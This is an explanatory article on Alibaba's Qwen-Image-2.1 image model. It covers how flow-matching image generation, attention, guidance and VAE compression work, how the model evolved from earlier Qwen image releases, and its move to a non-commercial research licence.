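# Qwen-Image-2.1: a 7-billion-parameter model for generating and editing images

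## What Qwen-Image-2.1 is and how such a model makes an image

Qwen-Image-2.1 is an AI model that makes images from written descriptions and edits existing images according to written instructions. Alibaba's Qwen team released it on 20 September 2026 and put its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, on Hugging Face and ModelScope, two sites that host models for download. Qwen's first image models split the work between one set of weights for making pictures and another for changing them. In 2.1 a single set does both, which Cornelißen (2026), in *Modell-News*, counts as technical progress and a simplification at once. (The permissive Apache 2.0 licence has gone, so "open weights" describes the release better than "open source".)

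According to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026), the model can combine up to ten reference images in one picture. A reference image might show a person or a product that has to stay recognisable in the result. The model can also produce images with transparent areas, such as a logo with no background, and users can circle or paint over the part of a picture they want to change. TechNode also reports that Qwen aimed to balance image quality, efficiency and cost.

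Its output is "native 2K", which means the model generates images about two thousand pixels across directly, without a second program to enlarge them. The guide *Qwen-Image-2.1* from Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed copies of open models, lists some of Qwen's preset sizes: 2048×2048 for a square, 2752×1536 for widescreen, and 1536×2752 for a phone held upright.

The figure most often cited for Qwen-Image-2.1 is its 7 billion parameters, or weights, but this counts only one of the model's three parts. Understanding the other two requires knowing how this type of model produces an image. The Qwen Team's long technical account, *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), covers the previous version, so its details may not hold for 2.1.

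### Latents

A square 2K image has 2048 × 2048 pixels, about 4.2 million. Each pixel is three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the whole image is about 12.6 million numbers. Most of them add little information because neighbouring pixels are often nearly the same, as on a white wall.

The model does its main work on a compressed version of the image. A network called a variational autoencoder, or VAE, converts between the two. Its encoder turns an image into a much smaller grid, called the latent, in which each cell holds a short list of numbers describing one patch of the picture. Its decoder turns a latent back into pixels. Developers train the encoder and decoder together until the decoded image closely resembles the original. In Qwen-Image-2.0, each cell stands for a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, so a 2K square image becomes a grid of 128 by 128, or 16,384 cells.

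The drawback is that if the decoder cannot draw something, such as very small lettering, the model cannot produce it, however good the latent is.

### Noise, and the line from noise to image

The part of the model that creates the picture, the generator, learns its job by repairing damage. During training, a program takes the latent $x$ of a real image and draws a second grid of the same shape filled with random numbers from a bell curve. This second grid is the noise. The program then mixes the two:

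$$x_t = (1-t)\,x + t\cdot\text{noise}$$

The number $t$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the mixture is noise. At $t=0$ the mixture is the clean latent, at $t=0.5$ it is half latent and half noise, and at $t=1$ it is only noise. The same formula appears in the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, where the team explains how it trained a faster variant.

As $t$ rises from 0 to 1, every number in the grid moves in a straight line from its clean value to its noise value. The speed and direction of that movement is the velocity, and differentiating the formula with respect to $t$ gives it directly:

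$$v = \text{noise} - x$$

The generator receives the mixture $x_t$, the value of $t$ and a representation of the image's caption, and has to predict the velocity $v$. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and the true velocity, over a very large number of images, noise grids and values of $t$. This method is called flow matching. It is closely related to the older diffusion methods, and people in the field still say "diffusion model" for both.

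If one number in the grid has a clean value of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.4, then at $t=0.75$ the mixture is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1, and the velocity is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. A network that predicts this velocity correctly can reverse the movement. Going back by 0.25 in $t$ gives −0.1 − 0.25 × (−1.2) = 0.2, which is the mixture at $t=0.5$. Going back by the full 0.75 gives 0.8, the clean value.

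One jump is enough in the example, but the real network needs many small steps because it isn't given the clean image. Many different images could lie behind the same noisy grid, and the prediction that minimises squared error is the average over all of them. At $t=1$ the grid is pure noise, so a single jump from there lands on the average of every picture that fits the caption, which is a blur of red bicycles of all makes in all positions. After each small step, the grid fits fewer pictures well, so the next prediction averages over fewer candidates.

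Each such move is a denoising step. With a step of size $\Delta$ the rule is

$$x_{t-\Delta} = x_t - \Delta\cdot v_{\text{predicted}}$$

which mathematicians know as an Euler step, the simplest way to follow a curve when all one has is its direction at each point. Modular's *pipelines.architectures.qwen image*, the documentation for one company's software version of the first Qwen-Image, describes a denoising step as exactly this, a single Euler update. For 2.1 itself the evidence is in the settings. Unsloth suggests the Euler method for one of the two programs it covers, and for both it mentions a "flow shift", an adjustment to how the steps are spaced in flow-matching models. The baseline for 2.1 is 40 steps.

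### Tokens and attention

The generator is a transformer, the type of network used in chatbots. It works on a sequence of tokens. A text token is a word or part of a word, and an image token is a cell of the latent grid. The network represents each token as a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers that each revise them.

Some of the work in a layer concerns each token by itself. The exchange between tokens happens in attention. From every token's vector the layer computes three new ones: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query of token $i$ with the key of each token $j$ and turns the results into shares $a_{ij}$ that add up to 1:

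$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each query vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the products from growing too large. Token $i$ then receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its share, so tokens whose keys match the query well contribute more. Training determines which queries match which keys.

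In an image model, this lets a latent cell in the middle of the picture draw on the text token for "bicycle", which is how the prompt influences the image. The cell can also draw on other latent cells, which is how the two wheels come out the same size.

Attention also makes compression especially useful. It compares every token with every other token, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sequence length. With 16,384 latent cells, each layer compares about 268 million pairs. If every pixel were a token, each layer would compare about 17.6 trillion, some 65,000 times as many.

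### Guidance

A generator that simply follows its predicted velocity often produces images that fit the prompt only loosely. Classifier-free guidance is the usual remedy. At each step the generator makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt. The difference between them is what the prompt contributes, and the program multiplies that difference by a guidance scale $w$:

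$$v = v_{\text{empty}} + w\,(v_{\text{prompt}} - v_{\text{empty}})$$

If the model predicts −0.9 for one number in the grid with the empty prompt and −1.2 with the real prompt, the step uses −1.5 when $w=2$ and −2.7 when $w=6$. Both values lie beyond either prediction. Moderate values of $w$ make the picture match the prompt better, but very high ones push the latent into regions that no training image occupied, and colours and contrast become harsh.

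For this to work, the generator must have been trained on some examples without a prompt. Qwen-Image-2.0 was trained with a 10% dropout rate for this purpose, so in about one training example in ten, the model got no condition and predicted the velocity from the noisy latent alone.

When $w=1$, the two empty-prompt terms cancel and leave the ordinary prediction, so Unsloth describes a scale of 1.0 as guidance switched off. It recommends this setting for 2.1 in Diffusers, Hugging Face's software library for models of this kind. For stable-diffusion.cpp, a separate program, it passes on an example with a scale of 6.0. The two settings produce different-looking images, and the higher one roughly doubles the generator's work because it requires a second prediction at each step.

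Users can also replace the empty prompt with a negative prompt, which names what they don't want (such as "blurry"), and guidance then steers the image away from it. According to Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* for the first Qwen-Image, turning guidance on requires a negative prompt, but it can be blank.

### From "a red bicycle against a white wall" to pixels

Qwen-Image-2.1 uses three networks to handle a request. The condition encoder turns the user's input into vectors, the generator produces a latent, and the VAE converts between latents and pixels. The Qwen team describes this division for 2.0, and it also holds for 2.1. *Qwen-Image-2.1-GGUF*, Unsloth's download page for a compressed copy, states that the file contains only the denoiser and that users also need the VAE and the Qwen3-VL text encoder.

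Suppose a user types "a red bicycle against a white wall" and asks for a 2K square image. The text goes first to the condition encoder, Qwen3-VL, which is a vision-language model, meaning a language model that also accepts images. Qwen3-VL was built to answer questions, but here the program uses only the vectors it computes for each token. A language model of this type lets each word draw on the words before it, so the vector for "bicycle" already contains the information that the bicycle is red, and the vector for "wall" that the wall is white. Keeping the two colours apart is a large part of the difficulty of such a prompt, and the encoder does some of this work before any image exists.

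Next the program fills a latent grid with random noise. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that the user can fix. Changing the seed gives a different picture, while reusing it with the same prompt, settings and software should reproduce the original.

Then the 40 denoising steps begin at $t=1$. In each step, the generator takes in the prompt's vectors, the current latent and the value of $t$, and returns a velocity for every number in the grid. The program subtracts a small multiple of each velocity from the corresponding number. This multiple would be 1/40 if the steps were evenly spaced, but the schedule is usually uneven. The early steps tend to determine the large features, such as where the bicycle stands and where the wall meets the ground. The spokes, the texture of the plaster and the edge of the shadow come later, when little noise remains to hide them.

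At $t=0$ the latent is clean, and the VAE's decoder converts it to 2048 × 2048 pixels in one pass. The VAE's encoder was not used, since there was no image to compress. The condition encoder has run once, and the generator 40 times, or 80 with guidance.

### "Make the bicycle blue"

The user now gives the finished picture back with a new instruction, such as "make the bicycle blue." The model needs the picture as input too, because the words alone don't specify which bicycle to change or what should stay as it was.

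Qwen-Image-Edit, Qwen's 2025 editing model, processes the input image in two ways, according to its page. The image goes to a vision-language model for control over meaning and to the VAE's encoder for control over appearance. The vision-language model can recognize a bicycle in the picture and connect the instruction to its paint. It is much less suited to recording the exact grain of the wall, so that detail comes from the VAE latent, which is made for reconstructing pixels.

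Qwen-Image-2.0 has a variation on this. Qwen3-VL processes image and instruction and returns vectors for both. The program then throws away the vectors for the image, puts the VAE latent $\mathcal{E}_x$ in their place and joins it to the text vectors $h_y$:

$$h = \text{Concat}(\mathcal{E}_x, h_y)$$

Computing image vectors can be useful even if the model then discards them. If the encoder reads the instruction after the picture, the vectors for the words "the bicycle" can already reflect the particular bicycle in the picture, and the model keeps those word vectors.

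From there, the output starts as pure noise and the generator removes that noise in steps, as before. But its sequence now contains a clean latent of the old picture next to the noisy latent of the new one, so each cell of the new picture can draw on the old one through attention. A cell in the wall can take nearly everything from the matching cell in the old picture, while a cell on the frame has to take the shape and highlights from the old picture and the colour from the text.

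The generator repaints the wall rather than copying it, and the new wall matches the old only as well as the generator has been trained to match it. This kind of model therefore always risks making small unwanted changes away from the edited spot. The Qwen team evidently considered this problem with 2.0, because one of the scores it used in the last phase of training measures whether regions that the user did not ask to change have stayed the same.

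An input image also makes the sequence longer. At 2.0's compression, a 2K input adds 16,384 tokens to the output's 16,384, and ten reference images of that size would add more than 160,000.

### What the 7 billion counts

Qwen's figure of 7 billion parameters covers only the image generator, or the "visual generation component" in TechNode's wording. Unsloth describes 2.1 as combining this generator with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL encoder, which brings the total to about 15 billion. The VAE would add little to that if it is similar in size to the one in 2.0, whose two halves have 79 million and 259 million parameters.

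The size of Unsloth's 8-bit copy of the model suggests that the 7 billion parameters don't include the encoder, which has 8 billion more. The copy takes up 7.26 gigabytes, which at 8 bits (one byte) per parameter is only enough for about 7 billion parameters.

It is reasonable to quote the smaller number, 7 billion, because the generator's size mostly determines how long a user waits. For a plain text prompt, the encoder runs once, over perhaps a few dozen tokens, while the generator runs 40 times or more over thousands, so the generator takes up nearly all the computing time. For someone who wants to download the model and run it at home, 15 billion is the better figure, since the encoder also has to be stored and loaded at least briefly.

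Making a picture with Qwen's models may involve more than 15 billion parameters. With 2.0, the team also trained a prompt enhancer, a language model that rewrites a short request as a long, detailed one before the condition encoder receives it. This optional enhancer is built from Qwen3.5-9B, which has about 9 billion parameters, more than 2.1's entire generator.

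## From separate 20-billion-parameter models to one 7-billion-parameter model

Seven billion parameters is small compared with Qwen's earlier image models. The first, Qwen-Image, came out in August 2025 with a 20-billion-parameter generator, and editing needed a second model of the same size. The table lists the main releases between that model and 2.1 by date. The version numbers don't follow the release order, because 2.1 came out two months after 3.0.

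| Model | Date | Generator size | Tasks | Weights published | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | 20 billion | text to image | yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit, up to version 2511 | from August 2025 | 20 billion | editing | yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen-Image-Layered | December 2025 | 20 billion | splitting an image into transparent layers | yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | December 2025 | 20 billion | text to image | yes | Apache 2.0 |
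| Qwen-Image-2.0 | February 2026 | 7 billion | text to image, editing | no | none for the weights |
| Qwen-Image-3.0 | July 2026 | not published | at least text to image | no | none for the weights |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | September 2026 | 7 billion | text to image, editing, transparent images | yes | Qwen Research License |

### The separate models of 2025

When Qwen announced the first Qwen-Image, it highlighted the model's ability to draw text inside pictures, in Chinese as well as English and over several lines or whole paragraphs, and to edit images without spoiling the parts that should stay. But the weights first available for download only turned text into images. Willison (2025), in *Qwen-Image*, a blog post from the day of the release, noted the Apache 2.0 licence and that Qwen was keeping the editing version for later.

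That version became Qwen-Image-Edit, which had its own weights and updates. The four digits in the updates' names stand for a year and a month, so 2511 is the version numbered for November 2025. Qwen introduced Qwen-Image-2512 as the December update to the text-to-image model, and said that it made people look less artificial and natural detail finer. Because the editing model had separate weights, someone retouching a portrait with 2511 did not get those changes.

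Qwen-Image-Layered added a third set of weights for the narrower task of splitting a picture into transparent layers, so that a user can move a figure without changing the background.

No earlier Qwen model could serve as the baseline for both generating and editing images, so the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* uses two in its examples. It compares 2.0 with Qwen-Image-2512 for generation and with Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 for editing.

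### The merger in 2.0

Qwen-Image-2.0 combined image generation and editing in one model and reduced the size to 7 billion parameters in February 2026. The Decoder's *Qwen-Image-2.0 renders ancient Chinese calligraphy* describes it as about a third the size of its predecessor and able to generate and edit images at native 2K. It also accepted prompts of up to 1,000 tokens, enough to specify every line on a presentation slide. In one of Qwen's demonstrations, the model wrote out nearly all of the preface to the Orchid Pavilion poems, a classical Chinese text, with a handful of wrong characters.

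Qwen treated the model's smaller size and the merger of generation and editing as selling points. One test prompt in the technical report describes a winter street in Beijing, where a balloon has the Chinese words for "generation and editing, two in one" printed on it and a delivery rider's jacket has "smaller model, faster speed" on the back.

According to The Decoder, the Qwen team said that months of work on merging its separate development paths had made the smaller size possible. Before 2.0, a user who wanted to both generate and edit images needed two generators of 20 billion parameters each, or 40 billion in total. If one generator of the old size had learned both tasks equally well, the total would have halved to 20 billion. The further reduction to 7 billion, by a factor of almost three, has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from a more efficient design (in 2.1, text and image tokens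 share their layer weights) or from better training. Qwen replaced the condition encoder and the VAE at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

The complete model also shrank less than the generator did. Qwen's published folder for the first Qwen-Image takes up 57.7 gigabytes, which is about 29 billion parameters at two bytes each, the usual format for published weights. The generator has 20 billion of these, and the encoder has most of the rest. The corresponding total for 2.1 is about 15 billion. By this count, 2.1 is roughly half the size of the first Qwen-Image, while its generator is about a third the size of the earlier one.

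Merging the two tasks also risks making the network worse at each than a network of the same size that learns only one. The Qwen team acknowledges in its technical report that existing systems rarely combine everything without losing quality. But both tasks require some of the same skills. A model has to draw letters whether it is adding a line of text to a photograph or making a poster from scratch, so better lettering in one task should help the other. According to The Decoder, one advantage of 2.0 is that gains in generation carry over directly to editing.

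In one example from the technical report, the team had several models add a 40-character Chinese poem to an existing picture. Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 produced barely legible characters, while 2.0 got them right and in the correct order. This is weak evidence that the merger helped, because the team chose the example and 2.0 differs from 2511 in many other ways, any of which could explain the better result. A proper test would train two specialised models and one combined model on the same data, at the same size, and compare all three.

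### Whether Qwen ever published the weights of 2.0

Evidence from Qwen's own pages suggests that 2.0 is not open under Apache 2.0, although several companies that sell access to image models describe it that way on their websites.

At launch, as The Decoder reported, people could use 2.0 in two ways. One was a paid interface for programmers on Alibaba Cloud, then in a beta test by invitation, and the other was a free demonstration on Qwen Chat, the company's chatbot site. There were no weights to download. Many readers of LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers, expected them to follow because Qwen had published those of the first model. (The Decoder puts that publication about a month after the first model's launch, but Willison's post from launch day already gives the size of the files on Hugging Face.)

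Three months later, Qwen had still not released the weights. When the technical report went up on Hugging Face in May, a reader commented to ask whether the model would ever be open source. Another reader put the chances at 50/50, reasoning that Qwen had published a report without weights for one of its other models and weights without a report for another. In August, Hugging Face's page for the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* still listed no linked model.

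That empty list isn't conclusive, since a model appears there only if its own page cites the report. But Cornelißen, writing in September, names Qwen-Image, Qwen-Image-Edit, Qwen-Image-Layered and Qwen-Image-2512 as predecessors of 2.1 that carry Apache 2.0 on Hugging Face, and does not include version 2.0. The vendors most likely based their claim on the older models' licence, assuming it also applied to the new one. In any case, a licence to copy and modify weights has no practical effect if nobody outside the company has them.

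LocalLLaMA users waited seven months for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen image model, which was released under a different version number and a stricter licence than they had expected.

### 3.0, and then 2.1

Qwen released Qwen-Image-3.0 in July 2026 without publishing its weights or parameter count, so outsiders can't tell whether Qwen stayed at 7 billion parameters or went back to a larger model. They also can't infer anything about the size or design of 2.1 from 3.0.

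Two months later, Qwen released 2.1 with its weights. The version numbers probably mark generations, with 3.0 as the newer one, which Qwen keeps on its own servers, and 2.1 as a further development of the older one. If so, 2.1 was the newest Qwen image model that anyone could download in September 2026, but 3.0 may still have been better, so a comparison based on 2.1 alone could understate what Qwen can do.

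Qwen-Image-2.1 may not simply be 2.0 with released weights, because their generators may be quite different networks. The generators are the same size, and both models generate and edit images. But Qwen describes the 2.0 generator as a multimodal diffusion transformer, the same term it used for the first Qwen-Image, while Cornelißen reports 32 single-stream layers for 2.1.

For users, Qwen-Image-2.1 made two main additions to what 2.0 offered. First, it produces transparent images directly, a task for which Qwen had previously offered the separate Layered model. It doesn't replace Layered in every respect, because separating a whole scene into layers is harder than cutting a figure out of a photograph. Second, its weights were released, making it the first model of this size in the series for both generating and editing images that people outside Qwen could download.

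### What one model changes in practice

Suppose a bakery owner generates a poster for a summer sale and notices that "croissant" is missing an s. With the 2025 models, the owner would make the poster with Qwen-Image-2512 and correct it with Qwen-Image-Edit-2511. The two models learned to draw letters separately, so the corrected word may not quite match the rest of the line. With 2.1, the owner can make and correct the poster with the same model.

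Qwen-Image-2.1 needs much less storage than the two separate models. At two bytes per parameter, each 20-billion-parameter generator takes 40 gigabytes. The encoder and VAE in the first Qwen-Image's folder take another 17.7 gigabytes. Storing both generators with one shared encoder and VAE took about 98 gigabytes, and storing both complete folders took about 115. The 15 billion parameters of 2.1 take about 30 gigabytes in the same format, plus a little for the VAE.

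A company that runs such models for customers also benefits from having one generator for both tasks, because the same hardware can then handle every request. With two generators, a server has to keep both in memory or swap them in and out as requests arrive, which makes people wait. Hardware reserved for editing also sits idle when most customers want new images.

The software also gets simpler. In Hugging Face's Diffusers library, a pipeline is the program that loads the parts of a model and runs them in the right order. The first Qwen-Image had a pipeline for making images, and the editing model needed another, so an application had to choose between them for each request. For 2.1-Turbo, a faster version of 2.1, Qwen lists a single pipeline labeled for both generation and editing. An application can send it a prompt with or without pictures and otherwise handle both kinds of request the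 same way. This is what the Qwen team means when it promises, in the report on 2.0, to unite the two tasks "without pipeline switching".

Fine-tuning is where the merger probably saves the most work. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples, for instance 30 pictures of a company's mascot, so that the model learns to draw it. Adjusting all 7 billion parameters for one mascot would be wasteful, so most people use a method called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to add to them. If $W$ is one of the large tables of weights in the network, the corrected table is

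$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is a tall, narrow table and $A$ a short, wide one. To take a round example, if $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ is 16 columns wide and $A$ is 16 rows high, they contain 131,072 numbers between them, less than 1% as many. The result is a small file that people can share and switch on or off.

The correction $BA$ is trained for a particular $W$. Added to a different $W$, it may have a different effect or no useful one. So a designer who wanted to put the mascot in both new pictures and existing photographs had good reason to train one LoRA for Qwen-Image and another for Qwen-Image-Edit, and to retrain when Qwen updated either model. In 2.1 both tasks use the same $W$, so one LoRA affects both. How well it works for each will depend on the training examples. With a LoRA trained only on finished pictures of the mascot,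 and no edits, the model may draw it well from a prompt but still disturb the background when inserting the mascot into a photograph.

ComfyUI Wiki's *Qwen-Image Family*, a guide to the series for users of the image program ComfyUI, mentions LoRAs from the community and controlnets, which are add-ons that steer a picture with a sketch or a pose. Those made for the 20-billion-parameter generator don't work with 2.1, because its tables of weights have different sizes and a different arrangement. People who already have such files need to retrain them once for the new model.

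### The licence

The four 2025 models are released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence. It lets anyone use, change, share and sell them. The main condition is that users must keep the licence text and copyright notices.

Qwen-Image-2.1 comes under the Qwen Research License Agreement instead. The change is easy to miss on the model's page, where it takes up one line among the technical details at the top. Cornelißen quotes the key part, Section 2, which permits use, copying, distribution and modification "FOR NON-COMMERCIAL PURPOSES ONLY". Commercial use requires a separate licence, available by email application to Alibaba's Hangzhou Tongyi Laboratory.

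The restriction covers use of the model as well as resale. On a plain reading, a freelance designer who runs 2.1 to make a client's advertisement is using it commercially, even if the weights never leave the designer's computer. The bakery would also need permission for its poster. A university group can study how the model handles Chinese lettering without permission. A company can also test whether 2.1 is worth licensing, if that is all it does, since Cornelißen counts evaluation among the permitted uses.

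Converting the weights to another format doesn't remove the restriction. The compressed copy from Unsloth carries the same licence label as the original, and so does Qwen's own Turbo version. A small business that downloads a copy from another source therefore has no more rights than if it had downloaded the model from Qwen.

TechNode's headline nevertheless called the release open source. The licence excludes business use, so it doesn't meet the usual definition of open source, under which a licence may not exclude any field of activity.

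Cornelißen sharply criticised the change, calling the licence the real news of the release and 2.1 a strong image model that people aren't allowed to put to work. The complaint mainly concerns teams that had built Qwen-Image into a product because it was free to use. They can't simply upgrade, and Cornelißen expects many to stay with the older, weaker models. The French site Developpez.com also reported, in *Alibaba Cloud lance Qwen-Image-2.1, un modèle IA de génération d'images*, that some observers had noticed that the Apache 2.0 licence was gone.

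Cornelißen reports no explanation from Alibaba for the research licence, but a commercial motive seems likely. Alibaba offered 2.0 through its cloud business and did not release the weights of 2.0 or 3.0. If 2.1 had come under the Apache 2.0 licence, any rival cloud company could have sold the same service without paying Alibaba. The research licence lets Alibaba publish the weights and still charge for commercial use. It doesn't seem to reflect a general retreat from open licensing by Chinese developers, at least not that week, since Cornelißen discusses 2.1 alongside a new China Telecom language model released under Apache 2.0.

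Businesses that don't want to negotiate can still use the 2025 models under Apache 2.0, because Qwen can't revoke that licence for anyone who keeps to its terms. They can also use GLM-Image, a 16-billion-parameter image model. According to The Decoder, the Chinese company Zhipu AI released it in January 2026 under the MIT licence, which is about as permissive as Apache 2.0.

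## How the prompt and the input images are encoded

The generator in Qwen-Image-2.1 works only on vectors, so two other networks first convert the user's words and pictures into vectors. The condition encoder, Qwen3-VL, processes words and pictures together, and the VAE processes only pictures. Qwen has described both networks in detail for Qwen-Image-2.0. Much less is public about the versions in 2.1, and the VAE has probably changed.

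### What the condition encoder supplies

For 2.0, the Qwen team froze Qwen3-VL, keeping the encoder's weights fixed while training the generator to use the vectors it produced. Freezing preserves what Qwen3-VL learned about language and pictures in its own, much broader training. It also saves computation, because training doesn't have to compute updates for billions of extra weights. The drawback is that Qwen3-VL learned to produce text, and that training didn't favour vectors that are good for generating images.

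According to The Decoder's description of the architecture diagram for 2.0, the encoder, Qwen3-VL, receives a system prompt (a fixed instruction that the program adds to every request), the input image and the user's prompt. The software for the first Qwen-Image does something similar. According to Modular, it wraps the prompt in a template, takes the vectors from the encoder's last layer, and drops the first 34 or so, which belong to the template. The template still affects the result, because the encoder can use it when computing the vectors for every later word.

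Hugging Face's *QwenImageTransformer2DModel*, the documentation page for the first model's generator, gives the width of these text vectors as 3,584 numbers. A prompt of 50 tokens is therefore encoded as about 179,000 numbers. The large width is useful because each vector has to represent its token in the context of the prompt.

### Two routes for an input image

Qwen3-VL supplies the meaning of an input picture, and the VAE's latent supplies its exact appearance. For example, a user might upload a group photo and write "put reading glasses on the man on the left". Qwen3-VL can find the man, but it can give quite similar vectors to photos of two different men with grey beards, so the model needs the latent to reproduce his face.

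The first Qwen-Image encoded input pictures with both a vision-language model and the VAE, which *Qwen ImageTechnicalReport*, a third-party summary of the paper on that model, calls a "dual-encoding pathway". The vision-language model was Qwen2.5-VL, an older model of the same family, and the team froze it too. For an edit, the generator received Qwen2.5-VL's vectors for the picture and the instruction, along with the picture's latent from the VAE, so each input picture appeared twice in its sequence.

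In 2.0 the picture appears only once, because the program puts the latent in place of Qwen3-VL's vectors for the picture.

This shortens the sequence, but the information Qwen3-VL extracts from the picture now reaches the generator only through the vectors for the words. That works only if the picture comes before the instruction, which is the order in The Decoder's description.

I expect the method to work best when the instruction names the thing to change. It may be weaker for a request like "show this room from the opposite corner", where a handful of word vectors would have to convey the layout of a whole room. The architecture section of the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* states the replacement but doesn't compare it with the older double encoding, so it's unclear whether the change made results worse in any way.

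Unsloth's guide doesn't cover what happens to the picture vectors in 2.1. The generator in 2.1 has a different layout from the one in 2.0, so it may also receive its inputs differently.

### f8c16 and f16c64

The VAE in the first Qwen-Image is labelled f8c16. The f8 means that it reduces height and width by a factor of 8, and the c16 means that its latent has 16 channels, so each cell of the latent covers 8 by 8 pixels and holds 16 numbers. Qwen-Image-2.0 has an f16c64 VAE, in which each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels and holds 64 numbers.

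For an image $H$ pixels high and $W$ pixels wide, the latent contains

$$N = C\cdot\frac{H}{f}\cdot\frac{W}{f}$$

numbers, where $C$ is the number of channels. A 256×256 image has 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 numbers to begin with. The f8c16 VAE turns it into a grid of 32 × 32 cells with 16 numbers each, or 16,384 numbers. The f16c64 VAE turns it into 16 × 16 cells with 64 numbers each, which is again 16,384. Both keep one number for every twelve in the image.

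The newer VAE reduces each side of the image by twice as much as the older one. Its latent has a quarter as many cells, but each cell holds four times as many numbers, so the total is the same. For a 2048×2048 image, both latents contain 1,048,576 numbers, compared with about 12.6 million in the image itself.

### From cells to tokens

Fewer cells should make the generator faster, since attention compares every token with every other. This is the reason the Qwen team gives for the 16-fold reduction. Whether it works out that way depends on a third number, the patch size, because a generator can bundle neighbouring cells into one token before it starts. With patch size $p$, each token covers $p$ by $p$ cells, and the number of image tokens is

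$$L = \frac{H\,W}{(f\,p)^2}$$

Hugging Face lists a patch size of 2 for the first Qwen-Image. Its generator therefore takes 2 × 2 cells of 16 numbers at a time and works on tokens of 64 numbers, each covering 16 by 16 pixels. That is exactly the size of a single cell in 2.0. The architecture section of the 2.0 report gives no patch size, which leaves at least two possibilities for a 2048×2048 image:

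| VAE reduction | Patch size | Pixels per token | Image tokens | Comparisons per attention layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (first Qwen-Image) | 2 | 16×16 | 16,384 | 268 million |
| 16 (2.0, if the patch size is 1) | 1 | 16×16 | 16,384 | 268 million |
| 16 (2.0, if the patch size is 2) | 2 | 32×32 | 4,096 | 17 million |

If 2.0 has a patch size of 1, its VAE doesn't reduce the number of tokens compared with the first Qwen-Image. If the patch size is 2, it reduces the number of tokens by three quarters and the comparisons between them by about 94%.

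There is some evidence for a patch size of 1, though it doesn't settle which patch size the team used in the full 2.0 model. The *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (Zhang, Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), Qwen's separate paper on its new VAEs, gives the token count as $HW/f^2$, the formula above with $p=1$. Its experiments also paired VAEs of 8-fold reduction with a test generator of patch size 2, and VAEs of 16-fold reduction with one of patch size 1. Both combinations give 256 tokens for a 256×256 image.

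The labels can also be misleading. Zhang and colleagues list the VAE of FLUX.2-dev, an image model from Black Forest Labs, as f16c128. *KVAE* (2026), a paper on a rival family of VAEs, lists it with 8-fold reduction and 32 channels. Both papers give the same quality scores for it, so they are almost certainly describing the same network. Four cells of 32 numbers make one bundle of 128, and Zhang and colleagues apparently counted the bundling as part of the VAE. Anyone comparing two models by their f numbers alone could therefore infer a fourfold saving that doesn't exist.

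The best available clue to the token size in 2.1 is a rule in Unsloth's guide that both sides of an image should be divisible by 32. The rule is consistent with tokens of either 32 by 32 or 16 by 16 pixels, since every multiple of 32 is also a multiple of 16. A 2K square would take 4,096 tokens at the larger size and 16,384 at the smaller.

### Compression, reconstruction and ease of generation

A VAE with larger cells can store more numbers, or channels, for each cell. The extra channels help the decoder and add almost no computation to the generator, whose first layer converts each token to a vector of fixed width. Zhang and colleagues built two VAEs with 16-fold reduction, one with 64 channels and one with 128, and the one with 128 reproduced images much more accurately.

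But the generator has to predict all those numbers from noise. A latent can store an image very well and still be hard to generate, for instance if tiny changes in texture change its numbers in ways that have little to do with what the image shows. Zhang and colleagues call how easy a latent is to generate its "diffusability". A VAE has to balance diffusability against compression and accurate reconstruction, and improving one of the three usually makes another worse.

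To measure diffusability, they trained the same kind of small generator on the latents of many VAEs, for 80 passes through ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They then computed the generative FID, which measures the distance between the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). The table also includes PSNR, which measures reconstruction accuracy (higher is better).

| VAE | Setting | Generative FID | PSNR on ImageNet |
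|---|---|---|---|
| First Qwen-Image | f8c16 | 17.68 | 33.42 |
| Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 | f16c64 | 9.52 | 32.72 |
| Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 | f16c128 | 10.29 | 35.90 |
| VAVAE | f16c32 | 6.03 | 27.75 |
| RAE-DINOv2-B | f16c768 | 6.64 | 19.24 |

Going from 64 to 128 channels improved reconstruction by more than 3 decibels and made generation slightly worse. VAVAE and RAE-DINOv2-B, in the last two rows, come from other research groups, and both were easier to generate from than Qwen's VAEs. But when the Qwen researchers ran pages of text through RAE-DINOv2-B, it reproduced almost none of the characters correctly. Qwen found a good compromise for a model that has to draw lettering, but the paper goes too far when it describes the trade-off between reconstruction and generation as resolved.

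The first Qwen-Image's VAE and the new f16c64 VAE led to the same number of tokens in this test, but the new one nearly halved the FID. A better VAE can therefore help a generator even if it doesn't shorten the sequence, which may partly explain how Qwen could use only 7 billion parameters. The test used small images and no text prompts, so the size of the gain may not carry over to a large model.

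Qwen-Image-2.0 uses an "intermediate variant" of these VAEs, according to a footnote by Zhang and colleagues. This variant has the f16c64 setting but slightly different parameter counts. The methods are largely the same, but none of the scores above were measured on it.

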